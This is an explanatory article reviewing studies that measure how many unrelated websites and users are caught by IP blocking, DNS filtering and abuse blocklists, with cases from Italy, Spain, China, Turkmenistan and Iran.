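The lookups in step 2 were done first, to study how many sites share an address. *Web Sites Sharing IP Addresses* (Edelman, 2003) covered 20.1 million .com, .net and .org sites that were working in December 2002, and is the source of the 87% figure for shared addresses in 2002. It also found that 69.8% of the sites were on an address with at least 50. Pennsylvania had just passed a law requiring internet providers to block certain sites, and most did so by address. Edelman pointed out that the people who chose the addresses had no practical way to know which other sites used them. CDT, an American digital rights group, used his data to show Maryland legislators how blocking by address could affect local sites. An Annapolis alderman's site and a guide to Hagerstown shared one address with 2001dirtyjokes.com and at least 344 other domains.

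Edelman also found that many of the domains behind a crowded address had no real content. The most crowded address in his data served 970,412 domains, all showing the same "under construction" page from the registrar Register.com. Other addresses held domains that were for sale. He put domains that only forward visitors to a site hosted elsewhere in a separate category, because blocking the forwarding address makes a real site unreachable by its own name.

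Shue, Kalafut and Gupta (2007) measured address sharing among domains in a web directory and in .com and .net. In the directory, 71% of addresses hosted a single domain, but only 24% of domains had an address to themselves. These shares differ because, as in Cloudflare's count, a few addresses hold very large numbers of sites. CSMG, the consultancy behind the 2012 figures for Ofcom, found a wider gap in its *Study into Websites Sharing Internet Protocol Addresses* (2012). It found that 64% of addresses hosted one site, and these held only 3% of the sites. To see how much parked names inflated the result, CSMG discarded every address with more than 1,000 sites. The average number of sites per address fell from 20.2 to 7.5, but the share of sites on shared addresses only fell from 97% to 92%.

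In 2019, Hoang, Niaki and colleagues repeated the count for popular sites (*The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade*, 2020). They looked up 8.6 million domains from two popularity rankings every day for two weeks. They did this from nine countries because a CDN returns different addresses in different places. Of these domains, 17.5% had an address to themselves, and 20% shared one with more than 1,000 others, up from 6% in the 2007 study.

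| Study | Names looked up | Domains with their own address | Addresses with only one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | 20.1 million under .com, .net and .org, 2002 | 12.7% | not reported |
| Shue and colleagues | A web directory | 24% | 71% |
| CSMG | 113 million under .com, .net and .org, 2012 | 3% | 64% |
| Hoang and colleagues | 8.6 million popular domains, 2019 | 17.5% | 70.5% |
| Habib and colleagues | All under .com, .net and .org, 2025 | 0.2% | 16% |

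The figures in the table vary both over time and with the list of domains each study used. Among studies that looked up everything under the three endings, the share of domains with their own address fell from 13% to 3% to 0.2%. Popular sites more often have their own, although Habib and colleagues, one of whom works for Cloudflare, found that only 9% of the million most popular domains did in 2025. The last column is more useful to someone about to block an address because it gives the chance that an address with at least one site has only one. That chance was about two in three in 2012 and about one in six in 2025.

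Hoang and colleagues also matched their domains against abuse blocklists, which list addresses reported for spam, attacks or malware. They used lists compiled from several sources by FireHOL, an open-source firewall project. Almost half of the listed addresses found in their DNS data hosted only one domain, and fewer than a tenth hosted more than 100. They concluded that blocking the addresses on such lists now causes minimal collateral damage.

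That conclusion is too strong, because the figure describes addresses and most of the exposed sites are behind a few of them. Suppose a list has 100 addresses, of which 50 host one domain each, 45 host ten each and five host 10,000 each. Half of the addresses are harmless to block, but the last five hold 99% of the domains. Any forecast that uses an average number of domains per blocked address has the same problem. The figure also leaves out addresses with no site. FireHOL's most reliable list held about 625 million addresses, and only 3,587 of them appeared in the researchers' data. For the rest, any bystanders are more likely to be people who go online from the address than sites hosted on it.

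They similarly concluded that blocking the addresses of censored sites would do little or no collateral damage. They looked up 957 politically or socially sensitive sites from the Citizen Lab's global list and found that nearly 90% of the addresses hosted only one sensitive domain and none hosted more than 11. But they seem to have counted only domains on the sensitive list. Their data contained an address with 382,000 domains, so a maximum of 11 would be surprising if they had counted every domain. Studies of addresses that governments or courts have actually blocked have had very different results.

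### Italy's Piracy Shield

For Italy, researchers could start from a nearly complete list of blocked addresses. Rights holders there use Piracy Shield, a platform adopted by the communications regulator, AGCOM, to ask for addresses and domain names to be blocked for carrying pirated football and, since 2025, films and series. Internet providers must carry out each request within 30 minutes, and nobody checks it beforehand. On 1 February 2024, in the platform's first month, a request to block one Cloudflare address cut off more than 40,000 sites.

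AGCOM doesn't publish the list, but a copy leaked on GitHub. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025) used it to make the first estimate of the damage. On 4 June 2025 the copy held 10,918 addresses and about 42,700 domain names, along with a note that the data were random. To check whether they were real, the researchers used two websites where anyone can look up whether an address is blocked, one run by AGCOM and the other by Infotech, an Italian internet provider. AGCOM's site requires a CAPTCHA, so they entered 7,624 addresses by hand. They found that the leak was genuine, since 10,766 of its addresses were still blocked and the other 152 had been blocked and later released. The leak covered about 99% of the 10,835 active address blocks that Infotech listed in total.

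For the second step they used OpenINTEL, a research project that looks up around 262 million domains a day. It omits most subdomains, such as shop.example.org, so they added a single scan of 1.8 billion names from public logs of TLS certificates. They also checked whether a domain's mail servers or name servers had blocked addresses, since such a block can cut off a company's email while its website still works. After matching, they removed every name that Piracy Shield had ever blocked directly, assuming these were real streaming sites.

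They then looked at the sites themselves, which most counts of this kind don't do. The table shows what remained at each stage, first for names still on a blocked address in June 2025 and then for names that had been on one earlier.

| | Still affected | Affected earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Names found by the join | 7,114 | 7,742 |
| Names that answered a web request | 1,931 | 2,220 |
| Unrelated to streaming | 510 | 665 |
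| Streaming sites | 617 | 411 |
| Impossible to classify | 804 | 1,114 |

(The last three figures in the second column add up to 2,190, thirty short of the number that answered.)

The 510 confirmed bystanders make up 7% of the 7,114 names that the join produced. Most of the others didn't respond. The block doesn't explain this, because the researchers sent their requests from outside Italy. Some of these names may have served email or an app, and many were probably no longer in use. Excluding the 617 streaming sites leaves 6,497 names, so a cautious range for bystanders is 510 to 6,497. The true number is probably nearer the lower end.

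The 97% figure for Russia relies on a rule that counts a site as innocent if nobody has listed it by name. That rule would have counted all 617 streaming sites as innocent. Among the sites that the researchers could classify, it would have been wrong about 617 and right about 510. Streaming services in Italy cluster on certain hosts, and the rule would be more accurate at a crowded Cloudflare address.

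A very small part of the list, 131 blocked addresses, accounted for 508 of the 510 sites. Three of those addresses accounted for more than 60 sites each. The sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery in Italy, and 19 Albanian sites on one address.

Many of these bystanders had probably arrived after the block. Piracy Shield's blocks have no end date, while hosting companies pass addresses from one customer to the next. Sommese and colleagues found 453 addresses that owners had leased out only after Piracy Shield blocked them, and all but two were still blocked. In May 2024, 325 domains came to depend on a name server at an address that Piracy Shield had blocked three months earlier. A Portuguese hosting company had rented the address from Hetzner, a large German provider. The company lost email contact with its Italian customers and, without knowing the cause, asked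 for another address. The disruption lasted 16 days. Over the 16-month study, domains were affected for about 320 days on average. The full average will be longer, because many of the blocks were still in force when the researchers stopped counting.

The study estimates exposure to blocking. It identifies the addresses AGCOM had ordered providers to block and the domain names that led to them, but the researchers ran no tests from Italian connections, so it doesn't show that every provider complied. They regard 510 as a lower bound because they checked only websites and couldn't see every name in DNS. The largest omission is blocks that had ended. Infotech's site gives no release dates, so the historical count covers only addresses still blocked in June 2025. It must exclude the Cloudflare address blocked in February 2024, whose 40,000 sites exceed the whole count. The study therefore measures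 the long-running damage from forgotten blocks well but misses brief, very large accidents.

### Spain's match-day blocks

Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked IP addresses that the football league LaLiga associates with pirate streams, mostly during matches. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, says the scale of the disruption is hard to establish because the providers are not transparent. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* identifies the blocked addresses from failed connections because no list was available.

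They took the connection attempts that OONI's volunteers in Spain had made between 1 January and 1 June 2026 and grouped them by address, network and hour. They treated an address as blocked on a network in a given hour if it met two conditions:

- The control server, in Frankfurt, had tested the address more than five times, and fewer than 1% of those tests had failed.
- Volunteers on the network had tested it at least twice in that hour, and more than 90% of those tests had failed.

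With ten tests or fewer in the hour, the second condition requires all of them to fail. With 100 control tests or fewer, the first allows no failures. These rules are strict, but one volunteer's bad connection can still cause two failures. If an unblocked address failed 5% of the time at random, two tests in the same hour would both fail about once in 400 hours, and the study covered a great many combinations of address, network and hour.

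The match schedule is a better safeguard against false positives than the thresholds, because random failures would not begin shortly before kick-off and end soon after the final whistle. To check this, OONI followed one address, 188.114.97.5, that volunteers had tested during all the match windows. For each period it computed the natural logarithm of (*f* + 0.5) / (*s* + 0.5), where *f* is the number of failed tests and *s* the number of successful ones. The score is zero when the two are equal. Six failures and no successes give 2.6, while a single failure gives only 1.1, so small samples count for less. On seven networks the score rose around matches and fell afterwards. Telefónica, Spain's largest operator and a broadcaster of the league, was among the most consistent in applying the blocks. Mas Orange showed little blocking until late March.

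On the network of the provider Digi, OONI also used a second signal, a certificate issued in the name of "Packetland" instead of the site's own. Receiving this certificate means that something on the path had intercepted the connection. An ordinary fault cannot produce it, so OONI counted an address after seeing it once.

To find the affected sites, OONI looked up 9.2 million domains four times a day from Spain and from a control location abroad. It then paired each hour's blocked addresses with the scan closest in time. Over five months, it found 7,441 blocked addresses and 554,507 affected domains. In most match hours, on several networks, four to 20 blocked addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. The highest hourly figure, on Telefónica's network, was 478,052 domains, or 86% of the five-month total, so the blocks repeatedly hit largely the same sites.

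### Why so few addresses held so many sites

Cloudflare's main network had 90.4% of the affected domains but 30% of the blocked addresses, while Amazon's had 2.1% of the domains and 58% of the addresses.

| Network | Affected domains | Blocked addresses | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 501,305 | 2,218 | 226 |
| Squarespace | 18,592 | 1 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare London | 18,021 | 2 | about 9,000 |
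| Amazon (main network) | 11,647 | 4,286 | 2.7 |
| Amazon (second network) | 2 | 811 | 0.002 |

OONI attributes the difference to the services the two companies offer. Cloudflare, as a CDN, serves many unrelated sites from the same few addresses, while Amazon mainly rents out computing power, and its customers often get their own addresses. Akamai is also a CDN, but it has relatively few sites per address because it answers lookups from different places with different addresses.

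The explanation is right, but the averages in the table don't show how concentrated the damage was. Interception on Digi's network accounts for 7,334 of the 7,441 addresses, and those 7,334 hosted only 10,759 domains in total. The remaining 107 addresses, which OONI found only through failed connections, must therefore account for at least 543,748 domains, or 98% of the total. Cloudflare's average of 226 domains per address combines many nearly empty addresses with a few that host thousands of domains each.

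The two headline numbers therefore come from almost separate events. Most of the 7,441 addresses come from one provider's interception, which a single test could reveal, while most of the 554,507 domains come from about a hundred addresses that several providers blocked outright. The average of 75 domains per address is not typical of either event.

### Testing the Spanish total

OONI says that at least 5.8% of "the internet's most popular domains" were blocked. Its own counts give 6.0% (554,507 out of 9.2 million), and rounding in the 9.2 million can't account for the gap. A larger problem is that OONI calls these the most popular domains. It compiled the list from three rankings of a million sites each, the Citizen Lab's test lists and public certificate logs, which record certificates for sites of any size. The rankings can contribute at most three million names and the test lists are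 small, so around two-thirds of the list must have come from the certificate logs. The figure is better described as 6% of a large mixed list.

The total also includes the pirate sites that the blocks targeted, and OONI names rojadirectatv.global and futbollibreonline.com among them. *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (2026), a report by the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, nevertheless called all of the more than 554,000 domains legitimate, and The Next Web's *Spain’s LALIGA piracy blocks knocked out 500,000+ innocent websites* (2026) made a similar claim. Removing the pirate sites would probably change the total little. All the names that Piracy Shield blocked in 16 months belonged to 13,294 registered domains. If all of those were also in the Spanish total, they would make up 2.4% of it.

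Names without a working site could matter more. OONI did not classify the affected domains, though it named examples such as Amnesty International's Irish site, the Australian Senate and the Linux Mint project. In Italy, 73% of the names that the join found did not answer a web request. Spain's share is probably lower, because part of its list comes from rankings of popular sites, but it isn't zero. Checking a random sample of a few hundred names from the total by hand would give a usable estimate.

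The total also doesn't distinguish partly blocked sites from fully blocked ones. Habib and colleagues found four Squarespace addresses with almost the same number of domains, while OONI found one blocked Squarespace address. If the 18,592 domains behind it had three other working addresses, many visitors would not have noticed the block. This matters less for most of the total, because on Orange's network the blocks were full in 92 of the 103 hours when more than 400,000 domains were affected.

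The timing of the DNS scans could have made the count too high or too low. OONI started the scans on 4 May 2026 and used the first one for every block before that date, so about four-fifths of the period relies on DNS data collected later. A site that moved to a blocked address in April would count as affected in January, while a site that left a blocked address in February to escape the blocks would not count at all. Large providers change their customers' addresses slowly enough that the overall scale is probably right, but the count for any one match in January is less certain than for one in May.

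As OONI says, most other limits lower the count. Its volunteers can only detect a block on an address that one of the tested sites uses. Some used OONI's *Bloqueos LaLiga* (2025), a test list that consists partly of domains earlier blocks had affected. The list steers tests towards addresses already known to be at risk, which makes blocks on them easier to detect but doesn't help find blocks on other addresses. OONI relays a complaint from the hosting company Vercel that the blocks had also affected GitHub Pages and BunnyCDN, yet neither name appears among the 36 networks in OONI's results. Either those blocks had ended before 2026 or the tests missed them.

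RTVE reports that as many as 550 addresses were blocked at once on 15 August 2026, the first match day of the new season, which gives a rough check on how many the tests missed. If blocking in the spring was on a similar scale, the four to 20 addresses that OONI saw in a typical hour were under 4% of the total. The tests probably missed a much smaller share of the blocked domains than of the blocked addresses, because an address with thousands of sites is likely to host at least one that volunteers test.

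The choice of domain list also affects the count. OONI found 18,592 domains behind its one Squarespace address, while Habib and colleagues found about 9.7 million behind each of Squarespace's busiest addresses. If OONI's address was one of those, a list of every .com, .net and .org domain would have produced a count about 500 times higher for that address alone. Most of the extra names would belong to small sites that hardly anyone in Spain visits. The total therefore depends on how far down the popularity ranking the researcher goes, and 554,507 is a minimum only for the number of registered names a block affected.

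### Short blocks and long ones

Spain's blocks affected 554,507 domains "at some point", about 78 times the 7,114 still affected in Italy. Both counts include dead domains.

Accounting for duration removes most of the difference. On Telefónica's network, OONI recorded 144 hours with more than 400,000 affected domains, or at least 57.6 million domain-hours. The Italian names, at an average of 320 days each, total 54.6 million. This crude comparison leaves out Spain's other networks and any match hour without enough tests, and it assumes that the Italian average applies to the names still affected. But it shows that a few thousand sites behind permanent blocks can lose about as much time as several hundred thousand that are blocked at weekends.

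Neither team had traffic data, so nobody can convert these hours into lost visits.

### The league's reply

LaLiga rejected the findings. According to Mediasat's *Антипіратські ініціативи Ла Ліги заблокували понад 500 тисяч легальних сайтів* (2026), the league said that OONI's method confirms only that sites were blocked during matches, not that the league was responsible. RTVE reports that LaLiga also denies that its blocks are massive or indiscriminate.

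The first point is fair about attribution, because OONI records failures on networks, not the blocking requests behind them. A provider might block an address for another rights holder whose broadcasts overlap with the league's, or keep one on its list by mistake. But the objection does not undermine the measurement itself, and any alternative cause would have to explain why seven networks blocked the same address around the same fixtures for months. The claim that the blocks are not indiscriminate is about how the league chooses addresses, and a correctly chosen address can still be shared with other sites.

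Cloudflare, which had the most customers among the affected sites, paid for part of the study. OONI says it worked independently, and it has published its data and analysis, so anyone, including the league, can rerun the count. The providers could settle who was responsible by releasing their match-day lists, with the time of each block and the name of whoever requested it.

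## Counting the names caught by a DNS filter

Unlike an IP block, a DNS filter compares the text of each requested name with a list of patterns and forges an answer when one matches, whichever machine the site runs on. It therefore overblocks sites whose names resemble a target's. These sites may use unrelated hosting companies, and moving to a new IP address does not unblock them. To count them, a researcher needs the filter's rules more than hosting data, but governments rarely publish those rules. Filters that check the site's name in an HTTP request or in the SNI field match text in the same way, so researchers usually study all three together.

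### One missing dot

Suppose a government wants to block an invented gambling site, bet.example. An engineer could write the rule in four ways.

| Block a name if it… | Effect on the target | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| is exactly bet.example | Misses www.bet.example | None |
| is bet.example or ends in .bet.example | Blocks the site and its subdomains | None |
| ends in bet.example | Same | alphabet.example |
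| contains "bet" | Same | alphabet.example, diabetes.example, tibet.example |

The second and third rules differ by a single dot. China's national filter, the Great Firewall, left out the dot in its rule for torproject.org, the site of the Tor anonymity software, so the rule also matched mentorproject.org and ventilatorproject.org.

The damage from the fourth rule depends on the length of the string. If every name consisted of 12 random letters, a given three-letter string would appear in about one name in 1,760, and a given five-letter string in about one in 1.5 million. Among 700 million names, the short string would match about 400,000 and the long one about 470. Real names consist largely of words, so a common string like "bet" would match far more.

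### Recovering a hidden rule

Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2021), in *How Great is the Great Firewall?*, recovered China's DNS rules from outside the country. This was possible because the filter inspects queries entering China as well as those leaving it. Their system worked in four steps:

1. It collected names from zone files (registries' lists of the domains under an ending such as .org), popularity rankings, web crawls and the Citizen Lab's lists.
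2. It sent a query for each name from an American university network to two machines in China that the researchers controlled. Neither machine ran a DNS service, so any answer had to come from the filter. The system tested each name at least three times a day and checked blocked names again from inside China.
3. For each blocked name, it added random characters before and after, with and without a dot, and tested the results. If both x7q.torproject.org and x7qtorproject.org drew forged answers, the rule lacked its dot.
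4. It grouped the blocked names under the shortest domain that still triggered the filter, which the researchers called the base domain.

The silent machines keep false alarms low, which matters because the system found only 311,000 blocked names among the 534 million it tested between April and December 2020.

In *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship*, Nourin, Tran and colleagues (2023) cut each blocked name into pieces to find the shortest pattern that triggered the filter. They then matched these patterns against a list of 718 million names on their own computers, without sending any more queries. In an early trial, the filter had stopped responding to their machine after a day and still did not respond more than half a year later, so they spread the main test of 15.5 million names over machines whose addresses they changed often.

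### Results from four filters

| Filter | Period of tests | Names tested | Names found blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, national (DNS) | April–December 2020 | 534 million | 311,000 |
| Turkmenistan | September 2022 | 15.5 million | 122,000 |
| Henan province, China | December 2023–March 2025 | About 227 million a week | 4.2 million |
| Iran | December 2024–January 2025 | Over 700 million | Over 6 million |

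Hoang and colleagues traced the 311,000 names blocked in China to 138,700 base domains. Most of the blocking rules were correct, with 113,800 covering a domain and its subdomains and 11,800 covering one exact name. About 13,000 were looser and could catch unrelated names. They counted 41,000 names (13%) as overblocked, and three base domains (919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com) accounted for 15,000 of these.

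In *GFWeb*, Hoang, Dalek and colleagues (2024) tested 1.02 billion names between February 2022 and September 2023 and found that the operators had repaired nine of the ten worst rules by adding a dot.

The filter also affects people outside China, whom a count limited to Chinese users would miss. A lookup from abroad has to cross the filter if it goes to a name server in China, and 5,100 of the 41,000 overblocked names had all their name servers there. Hoang and colleagues also found forged answers for 77,000 blocked names in the stored records of popular public resolvers, including Google's and Cloudflare's.

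Nourin and colleagues recovered about 16,500 blocking patterns used in Turkmenistan, about 6,000 of which caught unrelated names. These 6,000 matched more than 5.4 million names on the full list, 44 times as many as the live tests had found blocked. The pattern ".cyou" caught 887,000 names, including every domain ending in .cyou. The pattern "w.org", which matches a domain used by the blogging software WordPress, caught 217,000, including tensorflow.org and democracynow.org.

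Another rule blocked any DNS query for a name beginning with "doh.", and the researchers believe it was meant to block DNS over HTTPS (DoH) services, which encrypt DNS lookups. But it also blocked doh.gov.uk, doh.gov.ph and doh.wa.gov, because health departments use the same abbreviation.

The 5.4 million covers all three kinds of filter, not just DNS. Six of the ten patterns that caught the most names, including "w.org", applied only to unencrypted HTTP requests, and those six account for half of the top ten's matches. A browser that goes straight to the encrypted version of a site would not trigger them, and browsers increasingly do this by default. The total therefore overstates the loss to users.

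In August 2023, internet users in Henan, China, began reporting that they could not open sites available elsewhere in the country. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, found a second filter there, which reads HTTP requests and the SNI field but not DNS queries. It inspects only traffic leaving the province, according to Lantern's summary of the paper, so tests from abroad cannot detect it.

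Wu and colleagues counted 4.2 million domains blocked by the provincial filter and 741,542 blocked by the national one, according to Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025). They attribute the provincial filter's aggressiveness to the way it repeatedly blocked and unblocked whole domain endings, such as .org.uk and .com.au. Badly written patterns for single sites do not account for most of the difference. The 4.2 million is cumulative, so it includes domains that the filter blocked only for a time. At its peak, the provincial filter blocked ten times as many domains as the national one.

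*IRBlock* (Tai, Sengottuvelavan and colleagues, 2025) found that Iran's filter blocked more than six million names belonging to 3.3 million registered domains. The study counted a domain only if the filter had blocked it on at least three separate days, to exclude brief faults. Rules that blocked every name with a given ending, such as .il (Israel), .com.mx (Mexico) or .my.id (Indonesia), accounted for 1.7 million of the 3.3 million. Over the same period, OONI's volunteers in Iran tested about 2,700 domains and found signs of blocking on 1,300. A list of that size is too short to show how many ordinary Mexican business sites the filter blocked.

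### Deciding which names are innocent

There is strong evidence when a filter blocks a name, because the forged answer is visible and anyone can repeat the test. Turkmenistan's forged packets, for example, always carry the identification number 30000. It is harder to show that the censor didn't mean to block a name, because researchers have mostly had to infer the censor's intent from the name's spelling.

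In their study of China's DNS filter, Hoang and colleagues counted a name as overblocked if it contained a base domain without being a subdomain of it. This works well for mentorproject.org, which contains torproject.org. But if a gambling company owned 919.com and also registered a919.com and b919.com, the rule would wrongly count the two extra sites as overblocked. The rule also wrongly treats every subdomain as an intended target. The filter blocked cs.colorado.edu, which belongs to the University of Colorado's computer science department, and everything under it, including a site for course materials. The researchers describe this as overblocking, yet under their rule the course site is among the 270,000 names that China blocked "as intended". So is every blog under a blocked blogging service.

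Nourin and colleagues similarly tested whether the registered domain was related to the pattern. Their examples of names caught by overblocking rules include nordvpn.com and expressvpn.com, which match the pattern "vpn". VPN users in Turkmenistan may face seven years in prison, so these were almost certainly targets. The pattern "porn" caught pornhub.com, a likely target, but also antipornography.org, which probably was not one. Together, the two patterns caught about 1.05 million names. Counting all of them as targets would reduce the 5.4 million to about 4.4 million.

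The number of bystanders caught by Iran's rules blocking whole domain endings depends on how the target is defined, as it does for Wikipedia in Russia. The names under .il are bystanders only if the government objected to particular sites rather than to everything Israeli. Tai and colleagues describe the overblocking as inadvertent, which is plausible for .com.mx but much less so for .il. More than half of the blocked domains fall under such rules, so any estimate of the share of bystanders in Iran depends mainly on what the government meant to block. Comparing Henan's filter with the national one shows how much more the province blocks, but provincial officials may have wanted to block some sites that the national filter leaves open.

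Classifying sites by their content should be more reliable than classifying them by name. At this scale, researchers rely on commercial services that sort sites into categories such as gambling or news, and these services have large gaps. FortiGuard, which Hoang and colleagues used, had no useful category for about 45% of the Chinese base domains. One likely reason is that its crawlers work from outside China and received forged answers. In Iran, Tai and colleagues sorted 87,000 blocked domains that appear in a popularity ranking and found that 37% were adult sites. They left out the rules that block every name with a given ending, which are the most likely source of bystanders.

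A name's category doesn't show whether it was blocked on purpose either, since a news site may be a target or a bystander. Checking a random sample by hand would work better, as it would for the Spanish total. A sample of 400 names would give the share of bystanders to within about five percentage points, though names that can't be classified would add uncertainty.

### How many of the names are in use

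Many caught names have no working site. *GFWeb* could categorise only 79,500 of more than a million base domains, because many of the rest no longer existed or had no content. Only 13.3% of the base domains in the 2020 Chinese data appeared in a ranking of about seven million popular sites, and 1.3% were in the top 100,000. In Iran, the 87,000 ranked domains make up 2.6% of those blocked. These shares include the filters' intended targets as well as bystanders, so they give only a rough idea of how many bystander sites are in use.

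Active sites may also have no visitors in the country concerned. Turkmenistan has about six million people, of whom 38%, or roughly 2.3 million, are online. The patterns caught more than two names per user. Most of those names probably get no visits from Turkmenistan, while a few, such as tensorflow.org, may account for much of the harm to users.

### Replaying a rule offline

Once a researcher knows the rule, exposure is much easier to compute for a DNS filter than for an IP block. Measuring an IP block requires fresh lookups of millions of domains, but for a DNS filter the researcher only has to search a list of names for the text pattern. Anyone with such a list could also test a proposed rule before it took effect. If the engineer in the invented example had done this, they would have seen diabetes.example among the matches for "bet" and could have corrected the rule.

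The result is still an exposure estimate. Researchers observed blocking for all 41,000 overblocked names in China, because each one drew a forged answer, but most of the 5.4 million names in Turkmenistan match a pattern and were never tested. The Turkmenistan count may be too low, because researchers can only recover rules that catch at least one of the 15.5 million names they tested.

A replay also relies on the filter treating all users alike. In Turkmenistan, only about a third of the country's addresses triggered the filter, and neighbouring addresses could differ. In Iran, 6.8 million of about 11 million addresses did, but fewer than 1% of those belonging to two large mobile operators, MCCI and IranCell, triggered the DNS or HTTP filter. These operators may be exempt, or they may filter only connections that start inside Iran, which tests from abroad would miss. A filter may also treat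 the two versions of the internet protocol differently. Martiny and colleagues found that Thailand blocked on average 80% fewer DNS lookups over IPv6, the newer version, than over IPv4.

Rules also change, so a replay of China's 2020 rules would now count thousands of names that the added dots have since unblocked. In Henan, a replay of the .org.uk rule is correct only for the days when the filter applied it. To learn when such a rule is in force, researchers have to keep testing a few names it covers from inside the province.

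## Counting the users behind an address on an abuse blocklist

Governments and courts mostly block servers, so the bystanders are other websites and their readers. Websites, mail servers and company networks use abuse blocklists to refuse traffic from listed addresses. This affects bystanders who share one of those addresses or are assigned it next. Counting the domains at listed addresses, as Hoang and colleagues did, misses these people.

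*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who had to solve CAPTCHAs on every site that Cloudflare served. Someone else behind the same address had been sending spam, so many blocklists had added the address, and Cloudflare used such lists to judge visitors. Cloudflare advised getting a new address by resetting the device or asking the internet provider. *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, points out that some users cannot do this or cannot afford it.

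The harm from listing an address depends on how many innocent people use it, how long it stays listed, and how many of the services they want refuse listed addresses. Suppose 200 subscribers share an address, one sends spam, and the address stays on a blocklist for ten days. The other 199 are exposed for a total of 1,990 person-days. If one in 20 of the services they use refuses listed addresses, they lose the equivalent of about 100 days of one person's access. Researchers have rough figures for the number of people and days, but very little data on how many services refuse listed addresses.

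### Detecting shared addresses from outside

Ramanathan and colleagues found people sharing an address by crawling BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which each user's machine keeps a list of others and gives it to anyone who asks. The crawl worked in three steps:

1. The crawler asked one machine for its neighbours, asked those machines for theirs, and so on, noting each user's IP address and port number.
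2. It looked for addresses that appeared with more than one port. Either several users were behind the address, or a single user had changed ports and the old entry was still circulating.
3. It sent a message to every known port at the address. Replies from two ports with different user IDs showed that at least two people were online there at once.

To find addresses that pass from one customer to another, the researchers used RIPE Atlas, a network of small measurement devices that volunteers plug in at home. Each device reports its ID and the address it is connecting from. Over 16 months, 629 of 15,703 devices had at least eight addresses on the same network and changed them about daily or more often. The researchers assumed that the provider reassigned all 256 addresses in the block around each of those addresses in the same way. That could make the count too high or too low, since providers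 do not publish the boundaries of the address pools they reassign.

Both methods miss many addresses. The crawl finds an address only if two BitTorrent users are active there at the same time, and the RIPE Atlas devices are mostly in Europe and North America.

### What the 2020 study found

The team compared the results with 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020. These lists held 2.2 million addresses in total.

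| | Several users at once | Reassigned about daily | All listed addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed addresses found | 29,700 | 22,700 | 2.2 million |
| Lists with at least one | 60% | 53% | – |
| Average time on a list | 10 days | 3 days | 9 days |
| Removed within two days | 60% | 77.5% | 42% |

The study's best-known result is that a listing can affect as many as 78 users for as many as 44 days. These are separate maximums, and nothing in the study suggests that they describe the same address. The longer observation period was also 44 days, so some listings probably lasted longer. But the crawler found only two users at 68.5% of the shared addresses, and fewer than ten at 97.8%.

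Those user counts are minimums. Two BitTorrent users at one address may be two people in the same flat, or the only two BitTorrent users among several hundred subscribers behind carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT). If each address had one offender, the crawl implies at least 39,000 bystanders, counting one at each address where it found two users and two at each address where it found more. The true number could be many times higher.

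The 60% also needs care, because a list counts towards it even if it contains only one shared address. Dividing the 29,700 shared addresses by the 2.2 million listed gives 1.3%, but this understates the error rate because the crawler could not see most listed addresses. In the ten networks with the most listed addresses, it found BitTorrent users at only 6.4% of them. If that held everywhere, about 140,000 listed addresses were visible to the crawler, and roughly one in five of those had several users, compared with one in 25 of all the BitTorrent addresses it found. The calculation is crude, but a higher share among listed addresses is plausible, since an address with more users is more likely to have one who sends spam.

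### What providers see in their own traffic

A company that serves a large part of the web can look for sharing in its own logs. In October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, described how Cloudflare does this. They needed examples of known CGNAT addresses to train a classifier, and internet providers do not publish them. They therefore combined several clues:

- They traced the route from more than 9,000 RIPE Atlas devices to each device's own public address. If the route passed through a range of addresses reserved for CGNAT, the device was probably behind one.
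- They searched the names that operators give their addresses for terms such as "cgnat".
- They collected the addresses of VPNs and proxies, which also put many people behind one address, from public directories and by subscribing to the services.

The labelled data contained more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses without large-scale sharing. The classifier learned to separate them by the variety of software, destinations and connection patterns at each address and at neighbouring addresses. It was 98% accurate on addresses it had not seen, but the labels used to check it were themselves inferred. Operators who put "cgnat" in an address's name may also run networks that are easier to recognise.

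Cloudflare's customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as other addresses. Rate limiting means refusing requests from an address that sends too many in a given time. On average, Cloudflare's software classified 7% of the requests from a CGNAT address as automated, compared with 13.1% for other addresses, so a higher share of bots does not explain the difference. Giotsas and Fayed think the likely reason is that ordinary requests from many people add up to a total that looks suspicious.

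Cloudflare measured its own product, using logs that outsiders cannot check. Giotsas and Fayed conclude that Cloudflare's bot detection treats shared addresses fairly and that the limits its customers set cause the problem. Their evidence that the limited traffic was mostly human also comes from Cloudflare's bot scores. The factor of three is based on addresses rather than people, and they report no adjustment for traffic volume. A limit usually applies at one customer's site, so it affects only the subscribers who visit that site while it is in force. Estimating how many people that is would require the number of users at each address.

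Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, estimated the minimum number of subscribers behind a heavily shared address using only hourly request counts from a large CDN, evidently Akamai, where three of the five researchers worked. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly every day. They classified an address as massively shared if its strongest cycle lasted 24 hours and its three strongest cycles together explained more than 70% of the variation in its traffic. To find how many subscribers this implied, they added together the traffic of addresses known to serve one subscriber each. The total passed the test once it included 45 to 160 addresses, depending on the network, so they estimate that a massively shared address has at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

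These addresses made up 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses in July 2025 and sent 41.1% of IPv4 requests. The share of requests is the more reliable figure. When Hsu and colleagues tried the method on about 11,000 addresses in blocks thought to have one subscriber per address, it classified 2% as massively shared. Some of those may really have been shared, for example by a public Wi-Fi network, but an error rate near 2% could account for most of the 1.6%. Misclassified households send little traffic, so they would hardly change the 41.1%.

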